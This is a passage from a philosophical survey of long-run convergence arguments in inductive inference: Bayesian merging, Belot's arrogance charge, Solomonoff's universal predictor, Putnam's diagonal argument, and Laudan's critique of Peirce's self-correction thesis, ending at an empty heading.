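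Lévy's theorem implies that a Bayesian learner with prior ξ assigns probability zero to the event that she fails to converge. If ξ dominates the true probability measure μ, that event also has probability zero under μ.

The simplest way to achieve dominance is to give the true measure μ a positive weight w in the mixture ξ. Then ξ(A) is at least w × μ(A) for every event A, so even a weight of one in a billion is enough.

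Leaving the truth out of the hypotheses under consideration can prevent convergence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives an example in which an inquirer is sure that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3 and considers both equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. When heads are ten ahead, the odds for 0.7 are about 4,800 to 1, and when tails are ten ahead, the odds for 0.3 are just as high. With probability one, a fair coin produces leads of every size in both directions infinitely often, so she will swing forever between near-certainty that the probability is 0.7 and near-certainty that it is 0.3.

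David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that dominance also makes two inquirers' probabilities converge. If Bo's prior dominates Ann's, Ann is certain that his probabilities for all future events will approach hers. Bo's prior can dominate Ann's without hers dominating his. Suppose Ann is sure that a coin is fair, while Bo gives a probability of 1/2 to its being fair and 1/2 to its having a bias of 0.6. Ann is certain that Bo will come to agree with her, but Bo thinks there is an even chance that she will stay wrong forever. If each prior dominates the other, meaning that Ann and Bo agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that they will come to agree.

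Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later studied a weaker kind of agreement that concerns only the next observation. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, use it to characterize random data streams. Two people can reach this weaker agreement without reaching the stronger one. Someone who considers every bias equally probable will almost certainly come to predict the next toss of a fair coin almost as well as Ann does. But Ann is certain that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half, and the other person always gives that a probability of zero.

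### Belot's charge of arrogance

The philosopher Gordon Belot regards Lévy's theorem as an embarrassment for Bayesians, because it makes them certain of success even on questions where failure is the normal outcome.

Take the question whether there are finitely many types of particle, which no method can settle on every data stream. A physicist gives a probability of 1/2 to a discovery's occurring each year with an independent chance of one half, in which case discoveries will almost certainly never end. She divides the other 1/2 among hypotheses on which they do end. Given that they end, the last one comes in year k with probability 2^(−(k+1)), where k = 0 means that there are none, and the years before it are again like coin tosses. If the most recent discovery was in year j, where j is at least 1, then by year n the odds that there are finitely many types are

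2^(n − 2j) + 2^(−(n+1)) to 1.

She therefore considers this more likely than not once the record is twice as long as it was at the last discovery. Suppose that discoveries occur in years 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By year 9 she is 99.2% sure that there are finitely many types. The discovery in year 10 reduces this to about 0.15%. By year 99 she is almost certain that there are finitely many types, but the discovery in year 100 makes her almost certain that there are infinitely many. She will keep changing her mind forever, although she was certain at the start that she would eventually stop.

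Belot argues that such failures are *typical* in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of years to the record. A set of streams is *meagre*, or negligibly small, if the second player can keep the finished stream out of it whatever the first player does. On each turn, the second player can add a discovery followed by enough empty years to double the length of the record. The physicist then changes her mind on every turn, so the set of streams on which she succeeds is meagre, although she gives it a probability of one.

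The same argument applies to any *open-minded* prior, one for which every finite record has some continuations that raise the probability of the hypothesis to at least 1/2 and others that lower it below 1/2. Non-Bayesian methods whose verdicts further data could always reverse also fail on typical streams, and Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for that. He objects that a Bayesian who knows all this still cannot coherently admit any chance that she will fail. If she revises her prior to handle some of the streams that defeat it, the new prior will fail on others, and she will have to be certain that those won't occur either.

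Bayesians could forbid open-minded priors, but Belot finds this strange, because someone studying a physical system that is probably chaotic but may be periodic need not think that some finite record would settle the matter regardless of later data. Forbidding such priors also would not help with another task, forecasting snow. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated, which requires, among other things, that her average forecast match the frequency of snow on the days when she gives it a probability of at least 0.5. But if it snows exactly on the days when she gives it a probability below 0.5, it never snows on the days when she gives it at least 0.5. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Belot reports that every Bayesian forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical data streams, but grants that practical statisticians have little concern with calibration of this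 kind.

### Ways to be modest

Simon Huttegger replied that a topologically large set need not be probable, because topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability is a theory of rational belief. Topological size and probability often conflict. Zaffora Blando notes that the streams in which the frequency of ones approaches one half form a meagre set, even though a fair coin produces such a stream with probability one. On each turn of the game, the second player can add zeros until the frequency of ones is below 0.1 and then ones until it is above 0.9, so the frequency has no limit in a topologically typical stream. Someone who based her expectations on topological typicality would therefore expect the law of large numbers to fail for a fair coin.

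The topological standard also favours a dogmatist in the particle example. A physicist who is certain from the start that discoveries will never end is wrong only on streams with finitely many discoveries. These streams are countable and form a meagre set, so she succeeds on typical streams and her open-minded colleague does not. Topological size is therefore a poor measure of how worried an inquirer should be, though this does not answer Belot's complaint about certainty.

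Zaffora Blando also worked out which questions the objection affects. Suppose a prior gives every finite record positive probability. If a fixed number of observations settles the question, the Bayesian converges on every stream. If the hypothesis is verifiable, refutable or decidable in the limit, she converges on typical streams. The second ornithologist, for instance, fails on only one stream. But for every computable prior of this kind, there are more complex questions on which the Bayesian fails on typical streams.

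Adam Elga replied by rejecting *countable additivity*, the axiom that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this axiom, an ornithologist can assign probability 1/2 to the existence of a non-black raven and zero to the first one appearing at any particular place in the sequence. Seeing black ravens then never changes these probabilities, so she thinks there is an even chance that all ravens are black and she will remain undecided forever. Countable additivity rules out this prior because it requires the probability that the first non-black raven appears after the nth place to shrink to zero as n grows. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, by Nielsen and Stewart, extends Elga's reply to the strongest version of Belot's argument.

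Such priors can have worse consequences than indecision. Suppose someone chooses a whole number, either by counting coin tosses until the first head or by an infinite lottery that gives every number a probability of zero. An inquirer considers the two procedures equally likely. Whatever number she hears, she becomes certain that it came from the coin, even if it came from the lottery. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines how conditional probabilities can approach certainty for a false hypothesis in this way. This possibility makes it doubtful that dropping the axiom is modest.

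Convergence can still hold without countable additivity, and mathematicians are still working out how much of the guarantee remains. Nielsen claimed in 2021 that a strong form of convergence holds exactly when a prior meets two conditions, which correspond to the first two steps of the proof above. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe refute this claim with a counterexample in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026). The two conditions make the posterior accurate to within any given margin outside some improbable set of streams, but the strong form requires one improbable set that works for every margin. Combining the separate sets means adding infinitely many small probabilities, which countable additivity allows but finite additivity alone does not. The paper also constructs priors that violate countable additivity and still converge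 in the strong sense.

Brian Weatherson proposed *imprecise* priors, which represent an inquirer's opinion by a set of probability measures instead of one. Each measure gives probability one to its own success, but another measure in the set may give positive probability to the streams on which the first fails, so the inquirer need not be certain that any particular measure will succeed. However, she may learn more slowly or not at all. If one measure in her set gives a hypothesis probability zero, it will still do so after any evidence compatible with that measure, so the measures will never all come to support the hypothesis.

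### Judging a prior from outside

The statistician David Freedman proposed a test that does not depend on the inquirer's confidence in herself. A prior is *consistent* at a hypothesis if, when the hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates more and more tightly around it with probability one. Ideally, a prior is consistent at every hypothesis under consideration. Someone who is certain from the start that a coin's probability of heads is one third is also certain that she will converge to the truth, but her prior is consistent at only one of the infinitely many possible biases.

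For processes with finitely many outcomes, such as coins and dice, Freedman proved in 1963 that a prior is consistent at a hypothesis exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. The prior that makes every bias equally probable meets this condition, although it gives each individual bias zero probability. The prior of the inquirer who allowed only biases of 0.7 and 0.3 does not, because it gives no probability to the region around 0.5.

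The result changes if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as in a count with no upper limit. Giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of a hypothesis is then necessary but not sufficient for consistency at that hypothesis. For any two hypotheses, some prior meets this condition at the first but will almost certainly lead the inquirer to the second when the first is true. Belot notes that topologically typical priors give every neighbourhood positive probability, yet are consistent only at a meagre set of hypotheses. Freedman also found special priors that are consistent everywhere, so the problem is solvable if the statistician chooses her prior carefully.

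*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* calls consistency proofs "frequentist licenses for Bayesian practices". Lin adds that they restrict what an inquirer may believe today, because conditionalization ties her later opinions to her prior. In curve-fitting problems, consistency requires a preference for simple hypotheses, a version of Ockham's razor. In the raven example, an ornithologist who wants to converge to the truth on every possible data stream must give "all ravens are black" a positive probability, however small. This excludes the prior that treats every bias as equally probable.

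### A mixture of every computable predictor

No prior can dominate every measure, because there are uncountably many streams and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many individual streams. A prior that did dominate every measure would be reliable in every possible world. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff pursued a narrower kind of universality, based on what computers can calculate.

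A measure is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any finite record to any desired precision. There are only countably many programs, so one can give every computable measure μᵢ a positive weight wᵢ with a total of at most 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, builds a predictor from the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …,

where x is any finite record of zeros and ones. It predicts the next bit by conditionalization. Because ξ dominates every computable measure, its predictions converge to the true chances with probability one whenever those chances are computable.

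The mixture also has a guarantee on every data stream. This uses *logarithmic loss*, under which a predictor that gave the actual outcome a probability p loses log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/1,024 costs ten, and zero costs infinitely many. The probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and a predictor's total loss on the record x is −log₂ of the probability that its measure gives to x. Let μ be any measure with weight w in the mixture. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes wμ(x),

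ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x), and therefore −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The regret of the mixture relative to a predictor μ with weight w is at most log₂(1/w). For a weight of 2^(−20), the bound is 20 bits in total, however long the record is and whatever it contains. In meta-induction over finite pools, by contrast, the bound on regret grew with the number of rounds.

For example, suppose that the bits are the binary digits of π and that a predictor with weight 2^(−20) assigns probability 1 to each of them. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it assigns the actual digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. But at most about a million predictors can have a weight this large, because the weights sum to at most 1.

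The same bound limits errors in the mixture's probabilities. If the predictor with weight 2^(−20) gives the true probabilities, then by Pinsker's inequality, each time the mixture's probability for the next bit is off by 0.1 or more, its expected loss on that bit is at least 0.02885 bits greater than that predictor's. The expected number of such errors is therefore at most 20/0.02885, or about 693.

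The regret bound resembles what Reichenbach wanted. If nature is not computable, the mixture is not guaranteed to converge to the truth. But the methods people can use are presumably computable, and the mixture does nearly as well as any of them on every stream. Reichenbach's argument fits this case only if people can use the mixture too.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

As part of his critique of Carnap's inductive logic, Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence.

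Take any computable predictor. Calculate the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 as the first bit, and choose one to which it gives at most 1/2. There must be one, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Show it this bit, do the same for the second bit, and continue forever. The resulting sequence is computable, because the predictor is. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it does not converge. (If it computes probabilities only approximately, a bit to which it gives slightly more than 1/2 serves just as well.)

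One rule gives the next bit a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after m ones in n bits. For this rule, if ties go to 1, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule gives each 1 a probability of 1/2 and each 0 a probability below 1/2, so its predictions never reflect the alternation.

Any computable predictor loses at least one bit per round on its diagonal sequence, while a program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret relative to that program grows without limit. The mixture's regret relative to each computable predictor is bounded, so the mixture is not computable and no one can run it. Adding the program to the pool does not help, because the enlarged predictor, if computable, has its own diagonal sequence.

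### What Solomonoff and Levin save and lose

Leonid Levin built on Solomonoff's ideas and put the theory into a form that seems to avoid Putnam's argument. He allowed programs that print some bits and then run forever without printing more. The probabilities that such a program gives to the next bit being 0 and being 1 can add up to less than 1, so mathematicians call the result a *semi-measure*. Levin's semi-measures need only be *semi-computable*, which means that a program can approximate their values ever more closely from below but need not bound the remaining error.

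This larger class has an advantage over the computable measures because a program can list all its members, and a suitable mixture of them is itself semi-computable. The mixture therefore belongs to the class, and it dominates every member. One way to construct it is to feed coin tosses to a universal computer. The probability that the tosses begin with a given 20-bit program is 2^(−20), and shorter programs get more weight because their probabilities are higher.

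Sterkenburg explains why this does not produce a usable predictor. A prediction is the ratio of the semi-measure of the record with one more bit to that of the record so far. Even if approximations to both values only rise, their ratio can rise and fall. A second diagonal argument confirms that the predictions are not semi-computable. If they were, one could build a sequence by adding ones until a calculation from below establishes that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then adding a zero, and repeating. The probability must eventually pass 1/2 each time, because the predictor converges on any computable sequence, including one that continues with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives less than 1/2 to infinitely many of its bits, so it fails to converge on a computable sequence, which is a contradiction.

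Approximations to the predictions still converge in the limit, but the next approximation is never guaranteed to be better than the current one. Someone who wants a forecast has to stop calculating at some point. If she follows a computable rule for when to stop, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, she cannot really use the method.

The remaining predictor is reliable on every computable measure, but nobody can run it. The simpler mixture over computable measures already had this property, and its probabilities add up to 1. Sterkenburg concludes that a universal prediction method is impossible.

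Solomonoff's supporters also value his theory as a justification of Ockham's razor, because it gives more weight to sequences that short programs produce. A program's length depends on the programming language. Translating between two universal languages adds only a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages, so two versions of the theory can disagree about any given finite record. Sterkenburg adds that the proof of convergence uses dominance, which holds for any positive weights, so the proof gives no independent support to a preference for short programs.

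Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that the predictor is incomputable and defend it as an ideal for learners with unlimited computing power. They address the choice of language by giving the universal computer access to all the information a learner already has. A rival can then do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. They argue that this ideal helps explain why modern AI models generalize so well, and that these models may roughly approximate it.

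Their bound gives a reason to favour methods within a learner's reach over methods that merely happen to contain the answer. But as with meta-induction, a predictor that does about as well as its rivals may still predict badly. The claim about approximation also needs more support, since Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of universal computer and limits on computation. Any computable approximation must also lose the guarantee that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive.

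### No best method

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) broadens Putnam's result into a comparison of how often methods succeed and fail. Unlike Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, Belot's results require no weighting of the possible worlds.

Suppose a method must predict each bit outright and succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Any such method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on the uncountably many others. This is because, if it is right about every bit after the Nth, the method and the first N bits determine the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings of bits. If we allow infinitely many mistakes, provided their frequency approaches zero, a method can succeed on uncountably many sequences, but they still form a meagre set.

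A similar result holds for methods that forecast probabilities. The measures on which any such method converges form a meagre set, even when the method is the mixture of all computable measures. But as with Belot's earlier argument, a meagre set may still contain every world that an inquirer has reason to take seriously. Someone who believes that nature is computable has no reason to worry about the measures on which the mixture fails to converge.

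Belot also compares methods with one another. Every method that predicts bits outright has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and succeeds only where the original fails. If both the methods and the sequences must be computable, any method can also be improved. The improved version predicts the next bit of the original's diagonal sequence as long as the record matches that sequence, and otherwise copies the original. It succeeds on the diagonal sequence, and also wherever the original does, because any other sequence eventually departs from the diagonal one. The improved method is computable too, so it can be improved in the same way, and no method is the best.

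## Laudan's objection that self-correction was never shown

The convergence proofs so far concern long-run frequencies, predictions of the next observation, and hypotheses an inquirer can list in advance. Scientists also propose theories about things nobody can observe directly, such as atoms and genes, and later replace them with theories nobody had thought of. Larry Laudan argued that Peirce and his successors never showed that this process corrects its errors. In *Peirce and the Trivialization of the Self-Corrective Thesis* (1981, reprinted from a 1973 essay), he traced the idea of self-correction to a tradition in nineteenth-century writing on method that historians had overlooked.

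### How the claim shrank

Laudan connects the idea of self-correction with changing attitudes to hypotheses about unobservable things, in a history that Lugg (1984) summarizes and criticizes in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*. Such hypotheses flourished in the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers explained phenomena by the motions of tiny particles. They lost favour in the early eighteenth century as Newton's ideas spread. Then thinkers such as David Hartley, who explained sensation by vibrations in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage, who explained gravity by streams of invisible particles, began to defend them again.

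Nobody can check a hypothesis about invisible particles by looking at them, so its defenders could hardly claim that their method never erred, but they could claim that it would correct its errors. Hartley compared it to the rule of false position in arithmetic. Suppose someone wants a number that makes 15 when added to a quarter of itself, and guesses 4. This gives 5, which is a third of 15, so the right number is three times the guess, or 12. A wrong guess does no harm here, because the size of the error shows how to correct it. Writers in this tradition made the same claim for science as a whole, including its theories.

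Peirce inherited this broad claim. According to Laudan, Peirce should have shown that abduction, deduction and induction all correct themselves, but he discussed little besides induction, proved self-correction only for estimating proportions, and then wrote as if the proof covered everything else. In a passage that Bakalis quotes, Laudan remarked that Peirce could have argued, like Reichenbach, that all legitimate scientific inference reduces to estimating frequencies. Peirce instead relied on the mind's natural talent for guessing, which Laudan called "an inarticulate faith". The "trivialization" in Laudan's title refers to replacing an interesting thesis about theories with a provable one about frequencies.

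Lugg doubts parts of this history. Laudan held that belief in infallible methods collapsed in the 1820s and 1830s, but Lugg notes that John Herschel and William Whewell, two leading writers on method, still defended supposedly infallible forms of induction. Lugg also complains that Laudan studied what people said about scientific method more than how scientists worked. These doubts concern when and why the idea of self-correction spread, so they do not affect the objection that Peirce's proof was too narrow.

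Bakalis found a mistake that bears more directly on Laudan's argument. Laudan took a passage Peirce wrote in 1896, about a natural tendency of human ideas to agree with the laws of nature, to be about qualitative induction, the testing of theories. Peirce was writing about abduction, the guessing of theories, so he did not rest the testing of theories on a natural talent. But new theories come from guessing, and the gap that Laudan pointed out remains in that step.

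### Three claims

Laudan's analysis, as Bakalis and Mayo report it, contains three claims that need separate proofs:

- *Refutation*: in the long run, scientific method will refute a false theory.
- *Replacement*: science has a method for finding an alternative that is closer to the truth than the refuted theory.
- *Comparison*: given a refuted theory and an alternative, science can determine unambiguously whether the alternative is closer to the truth.

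According to the strong version of the self-correcting thesis, scientists have a method for refuting a theory and for finding a better one to replace it. The weak version requires only that they can refute a theory and recognize whether a proposed replacement is better, so the new theory can come from anywhere, even a dream.

All three claims hold for estimates, if we allow for chance. An inquirer drawing from the urn with 60% white balls might estimate 0.48 after her first 100 draws. Further draws refute this estimate. After 10,000 draws, the observed proportion will be close to 0.60, more than 20 standard errors from 0.48.

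The straight rule also supplies a replacement, the new observed proportion. The replacement is not always more accurate. If exactly 60 of the first 100 balls are white, the next draw can only move the estimate away from the true proportion of 60%. But the estimate after 10,000 draws is closer to the truth than the estimate after 100 about nine times in ten.

Comparing two estimates is also easy. If one person estimates 0.48 and another 0.59, the higher estimate is closer whenever the true proportion is above the midpoint, 0.535. After 1,000 draws, the observed proportion will almost certainly be above 0.535, so they can tell which estimate is closer.

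### From phlogiston to oxygen

Each of these steps is harder for theories. In the early eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and that metals also release it when strong heating turns them to powder. By the 1770s, chemists knew that metals gain weight in this process. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by proposing that metals take up a gas, which he named oxygen, from the air.

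The gain in weight refutes Stahl's theory only if phlogiston has weight and the metal takes up nothing else. Some of the theory's defenders suggested that phlogiston makes bodies lighter. The physicist Pierre Duhem later made the general point that a failed prediction counts against a theory together with the other assumptions behind the prediction, and doesn't show which of them is false.

More accurate data can even lead scientists to blame the wrong assumption. In 1815 William Prout proposed that heavier atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. As chemists measured chlorine more precisely, their estimates converged on the correct value of about 35.5, and many of them wrongly gave up Prout's idea. The false assumption was that all chlorine atoms weigh the same, when about three quarters weigh about 35 units and the rest about 37.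 In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) describes Prout's theory as one of several that were unsuccessful for decades even though, by his opponents' generous standard, the things they postulated exist.

Laudan objected that qualitative induction includes no technique for producing a better theory. Even when chemists agreed that something was wrong with Stahl's theory, they had no rule that led from the error to oxygen, unlike in Hartley's arithmetic, where a rule leads from 4 to 12. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later agreed that Peirce could not show that new hypotheses "will be increasingly better in some concrete sense".

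Bakalis replies that Peirce did describe a technique, which is to go back to the assumption that the test contradicted and modify it. Suppose a chemist takes a substance to be pure salt, which melts at about 801 °C and forms a solution with a pH of 7. The sample melts at 780 °C and its solution has a pH of 8. The chemist concludes that the salt is impure and can then measure the impurities. Bakalis adds that Peirce gave advice on which hypotheses to try first, such as those that are simple and cheap to test, and that scientists become more skilful with practice.

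This technique works for salt because the chemist already has the concepts of salt and impurity and only needs to choose between them, whereas Lavoisier had to find a new concept. Bakalis traces four successive hypotheses in Lavoisier's work, and Lavoisier's increasing skill may well explain why the later ones were better. But explaining how one very able chemist succeeded does not prove that chemists who persist must succeed.

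### Closer to the truth

The weak version does not need a rule for inventing theories, but it does need a way to compare them. Lavoisier's theory seems closer to the truth than Stahl's. But Lavoisier also held that all acids contain oxygen, though hydrochloric acid contains none, and that heat is a weightless fluid. To call his theory closer overall, one has to weigh its errors against Stahl's.

Karl Popper proposed a definition in the 1960s. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, a false theory is never closer to the truth than another theory. Since A is false, it has some false consequence f. There are two ways it could be better than B:

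- If A has a true consequence t that B lacks, then "f and t" is a false consequence that A has and B lacks.
- If B has a false consequence g that A lacks, then "either f is false or g is true" is a true consequence that B has and A lacks.

Any improvement in A in one respect therefore makes it worse in the other. The definition fails as a result, because it was meant to show how science can progress from one false theory to a better one.

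Counting mistakes is an obvious alternative, but Miller showed that the count depends on the language used to state the forecast. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Now call weather *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms the first forecast becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", with three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", with one. Anyone who prefers the original count has to explain why "rainy" is a better term than "Minnesotan", much as Salmon had to explain why "green" is better than "grue".

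### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford sharpened the problem of replacement in 2006. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. This is a good way to find the truth only if they have thought of the true theory, and Stanford argued from history that they often have not.

Stanford's main examples are theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the offspring. Francis Galton tested this by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and reported in 1871 that it had no effect on the colours of their young. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travel in the blood. In Stanford's view, Darwin did not consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because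 both develop from the same inherited material, to which the parents' bodies contribute nothing. Galton's experiment could cast doubt on Darwin's theory without supplying this alternative.

Unconceived alternatives also limit what scientists can achieve by comparing theories. Even if scientists could always tell which of two theories was closer to the truth, repeated comparisons would only lead them to the best theory they had considered, which might still be badly wrong. The inquirer who allows only for coins with a bias of 0.7 or 0.3 has this problem when the coin is fair.

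Later biologists did, however, think of the alternative that Darwin missed, so the episode is also an example of delayed success. Stanford's inference from past scientists to present ones is also an induction from cases that were not drawn at random. Still, given his examples, anyone who claims that a method of comparing theories must reach the truth has to show that the true theory will at some point be among those compared.

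### A missing proof and a historical argument

Laudan (1981) later extended his objection beyond Peirce, writing in *The Philosophy of Progress* that no account of convergence gives us reason to believe that science approaches the truth in the long run. He did not deny that theories are true or false, but he considered true theories an irrational aim for science because we do not know how to reach them, could not recognize them if we did, and could not tell whether we were getting closer.

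The ornithologist's question about ravens shows that Laudan's argument needs a further premise. She would not recognize that she had reached the truth, and her answers do not gradually approach it. But she can prove that her method will reach it, so she knows how to achieve her aim. Laudan's argument therefore applies to scientific theories only if nobody has a comparable proof for them.

Laudan proposed that scientists should instead aim to solve problems. A theory solves a problem if, together with the initial conditions, it entails a description of the facts that raised the problem. Scientists can check this without knowing whether the theory is true. Laudan admitted that he still needed criteria for counting problems and weighing their importance. Peirce had met much the same difficulty when he tried to count a theory's predictions.

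*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* contains a different argument, against philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd. They held that mature scientific theories are typically approximately true and that this explains why science is so successful. Laudan replied with examples from history. Physicists once explained the attraction between opposite charges with an electrical fluid that does not exist. Conversely, the atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemistry did so badly that most chemists abandoned it, although atoms exist. Success is therefore an unreliable sign that the things a theory describes are real.

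This argument relies on historical evidence, whereas his objection to Peirce is that a proof is missing. Either could be right without the other. A long list of abandoned theories is no evidence against self-correction, since a self-correcting method is supposed to abandon false theories. Even if every new theory so far had been an improvement, Peirce would still have had no proof that the improvements must continue.

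### Rescher's division of labour

In a 1978 book on Peirce that Bakalis discusses, Nicholas Rescher argued that science as a whole can correct itself even if its separate methods do not. Scientists can monitor a theory by estimating how often its predictions fail. If the failures become more frequent, they learn that they need a better theory, and they use the rest of scientific method to produce it.

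Bakalis objects that a whole cannot correct itself unless each of its parts does. A heating system is a counterexample, since a thermometer and a heater can together keep a room at 20 °C even though the thermometer cannot warm the room and the heater cannot measure its temperature. The system works because turning on the heater reliably warms the room. The weakness in Rescher's proposal is instead that he gives no comparable guarantee that looking for a new theory will reliably produce a better one.

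His proposal does support a modest form of the weak version, with predictive success in place of closeness to the truth. If one theory gets 900 of 1,000 predictions right and another gets 700 of the same 1,000 right, the first very probably predicts cases of that kind better. This assumes the predictions are a fair sample of all those the theories make, a condition Peirce said scientists cannot strictly meet.

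### Severe tests

Isaac Levi argued in 1980 that Peirce had anticipated the statistical tests and confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s. On this reading, an inference is justified by the known error rate of the procedure, which holds across many short inquiries as well as in one endless one. Levi gives Peirce a sound argument, but it covers only quantitative induction, as Laudan had said.

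Mayo takes a similar approach and extends it to theories. She thinks critics have misunderstood Peirce's "long run" as one sample that grows forever. She takes it to mean many repetitions of the same test, each with a sample of the same size. For example, suppose ten well-calibrated measurements show no change in a person's weight. We should believe them because such a set of measurements would very rarely miss a real change, not because more measurements would bring the average closer to the true weight.

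She therefore interprets self-correction as *severe testing*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

Her example of researchers who search 20 measures of health for a benefit of hormone therapy shows how this differs from convergence. They have a 64% chance of a false alarm, so their hypothesis passes with a severity of only about 0.36. Studying a thousand times as many women would make the spurious benefits smaller but would not reduce the 64%, because each test's error rate would stay the same.

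To correct the error, the researchers have to change the procedure. If they test each measure at the 0.0025 level, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. They could also test the one promising measure on new groups of women. At the 0.05 level, a useless therapy would pass three such tests in a row once in 8,000 times.

The same idea applies where nobody can calculate a probability. For Mayo, qualitative and quantitative induction differ only in whether people can measure a test's severity or must judge it roughly. Peirce gave more weight to a theory's success with new kinds of prediction, in her view because such tests are more severe. But Mayo (2020) holds that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. A hypothesis can pass a severe test on data that scientists already knew, provided that they did not arrive at the hypothesis in a way that would make a good fit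 likely even if it were false.

Severe testing answers Laudan's complaint that Peirce had nothing to offer for theories beyond his proof about frequencies, because it lets scientists detect particular errors in a theory without waiting for the long run. Passing a severe test does not establish that a theory is true or nearly true, because severity depends on what would have happened if the theory were false, and a theory can be false in many ways. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of the position that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. The prediction would almost certainly have failed if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. It would also have succeeded if Einstein's theory were true, since the two theories make nearly the same predictions so far from the sun. The test was therefore severe for the claim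 that gravity follows roughly an inverse-square law at those distances, but not for Newton's theory as a whole.

Mayo allows for this by saying that a severe test would have detected a *specific* flaw. Her thesis is therefore more limited than the one Laudan criticized. Inquirers can show that certain errors are absent, but no sequence of severe tests is guaranteed to uncover an alternative that nobody has thought of. A theory without errors can also be inadequate in other respects. Laudan (1997), following Duhem, considered a theory's failure to address well-established phenomena in its field at least as troubling as evidence that it is false.

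### Theories on a list

Learning theorists have the most direct reply to Laudan, because they can prove convergence for hypotheses that are not about frequencies. The method used to prove their characterization theorem refutes false hypotheses and supplies replacements from the inquirer's list. A replacement may be further from the truth than its predecessor, but the proof doesn't use a measure of closeness to the truth, so it avoids the problems with Popper's definition.

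Laudan's later statement about convergence was therefore too sweeping. For questions that meet the theorem's condition, there is an account of how inquiry reaches the truth, and the first such results date from the 1960s. But the inquirer's list of theories has to include the true one. Schulte's conservation laws in particle physics can meet this requirement. Each law assigns a number to every type of particle and requires the total to stay the same in a reaction, so physicists can describe all such laws in advance. In 1750, by contrast, nobody could have been sure that a list of combustion theories included Lavoisier's.

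One way to avoid leaving anything out is to list every possible computer program and look for one that reproduces the observations. If the observations follow a computable rule, some program on the list will match them, even if no scientist has ever thought of it. But Gold proved that no computable method can identify every computable sequence in the limit, a counterpart of Putnam's result about predictors. An inquirer limited to computable methods therefore has to restrict the list, and may then leave out the truth.

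Laudan also asked for more than a program that reproduces the observations. Such a program could predict the weight of every heated metal without implying that oxygen exists. It would fit two theories equally well if they made the same predictions, as Glymour's indistinguishable diagrams of the mind do.

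## What a long-run guarantee implies for finite evidence

Laudan's objection concerns theories for which nobody has a convergence proof. An older objection applies even to problems about ravens and urns, where the proofs are sound. In 1945 Rudolf Carnap objected to Reichenbach's justification of induction because, in Lin's paraphrase, long-run norms are unhelpful when people care about the short run. Salmon pressed a similar point against Reichenbach, his former teacher, in 1991, although he still hoped to rescue the programme. Inquirers have only finite time, and a method can behave in any way at all for any finite time and still converge.

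Schulte proves this in a few lines. Given any method that converges, any finite body of evidence and any conjecture, we can change the method so that it outputs that conjecture on that evidence. The changed method still converges because it differs from the original on only one body of evidence. It would still converge if we changed its output on every body of evidence with fewer than a trillion observations. Nobody will ever examine a trillion ravens, so requiring convergence doesn't rule out any conjecture an ornithologist could make in practice.

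### Never giving up the truth

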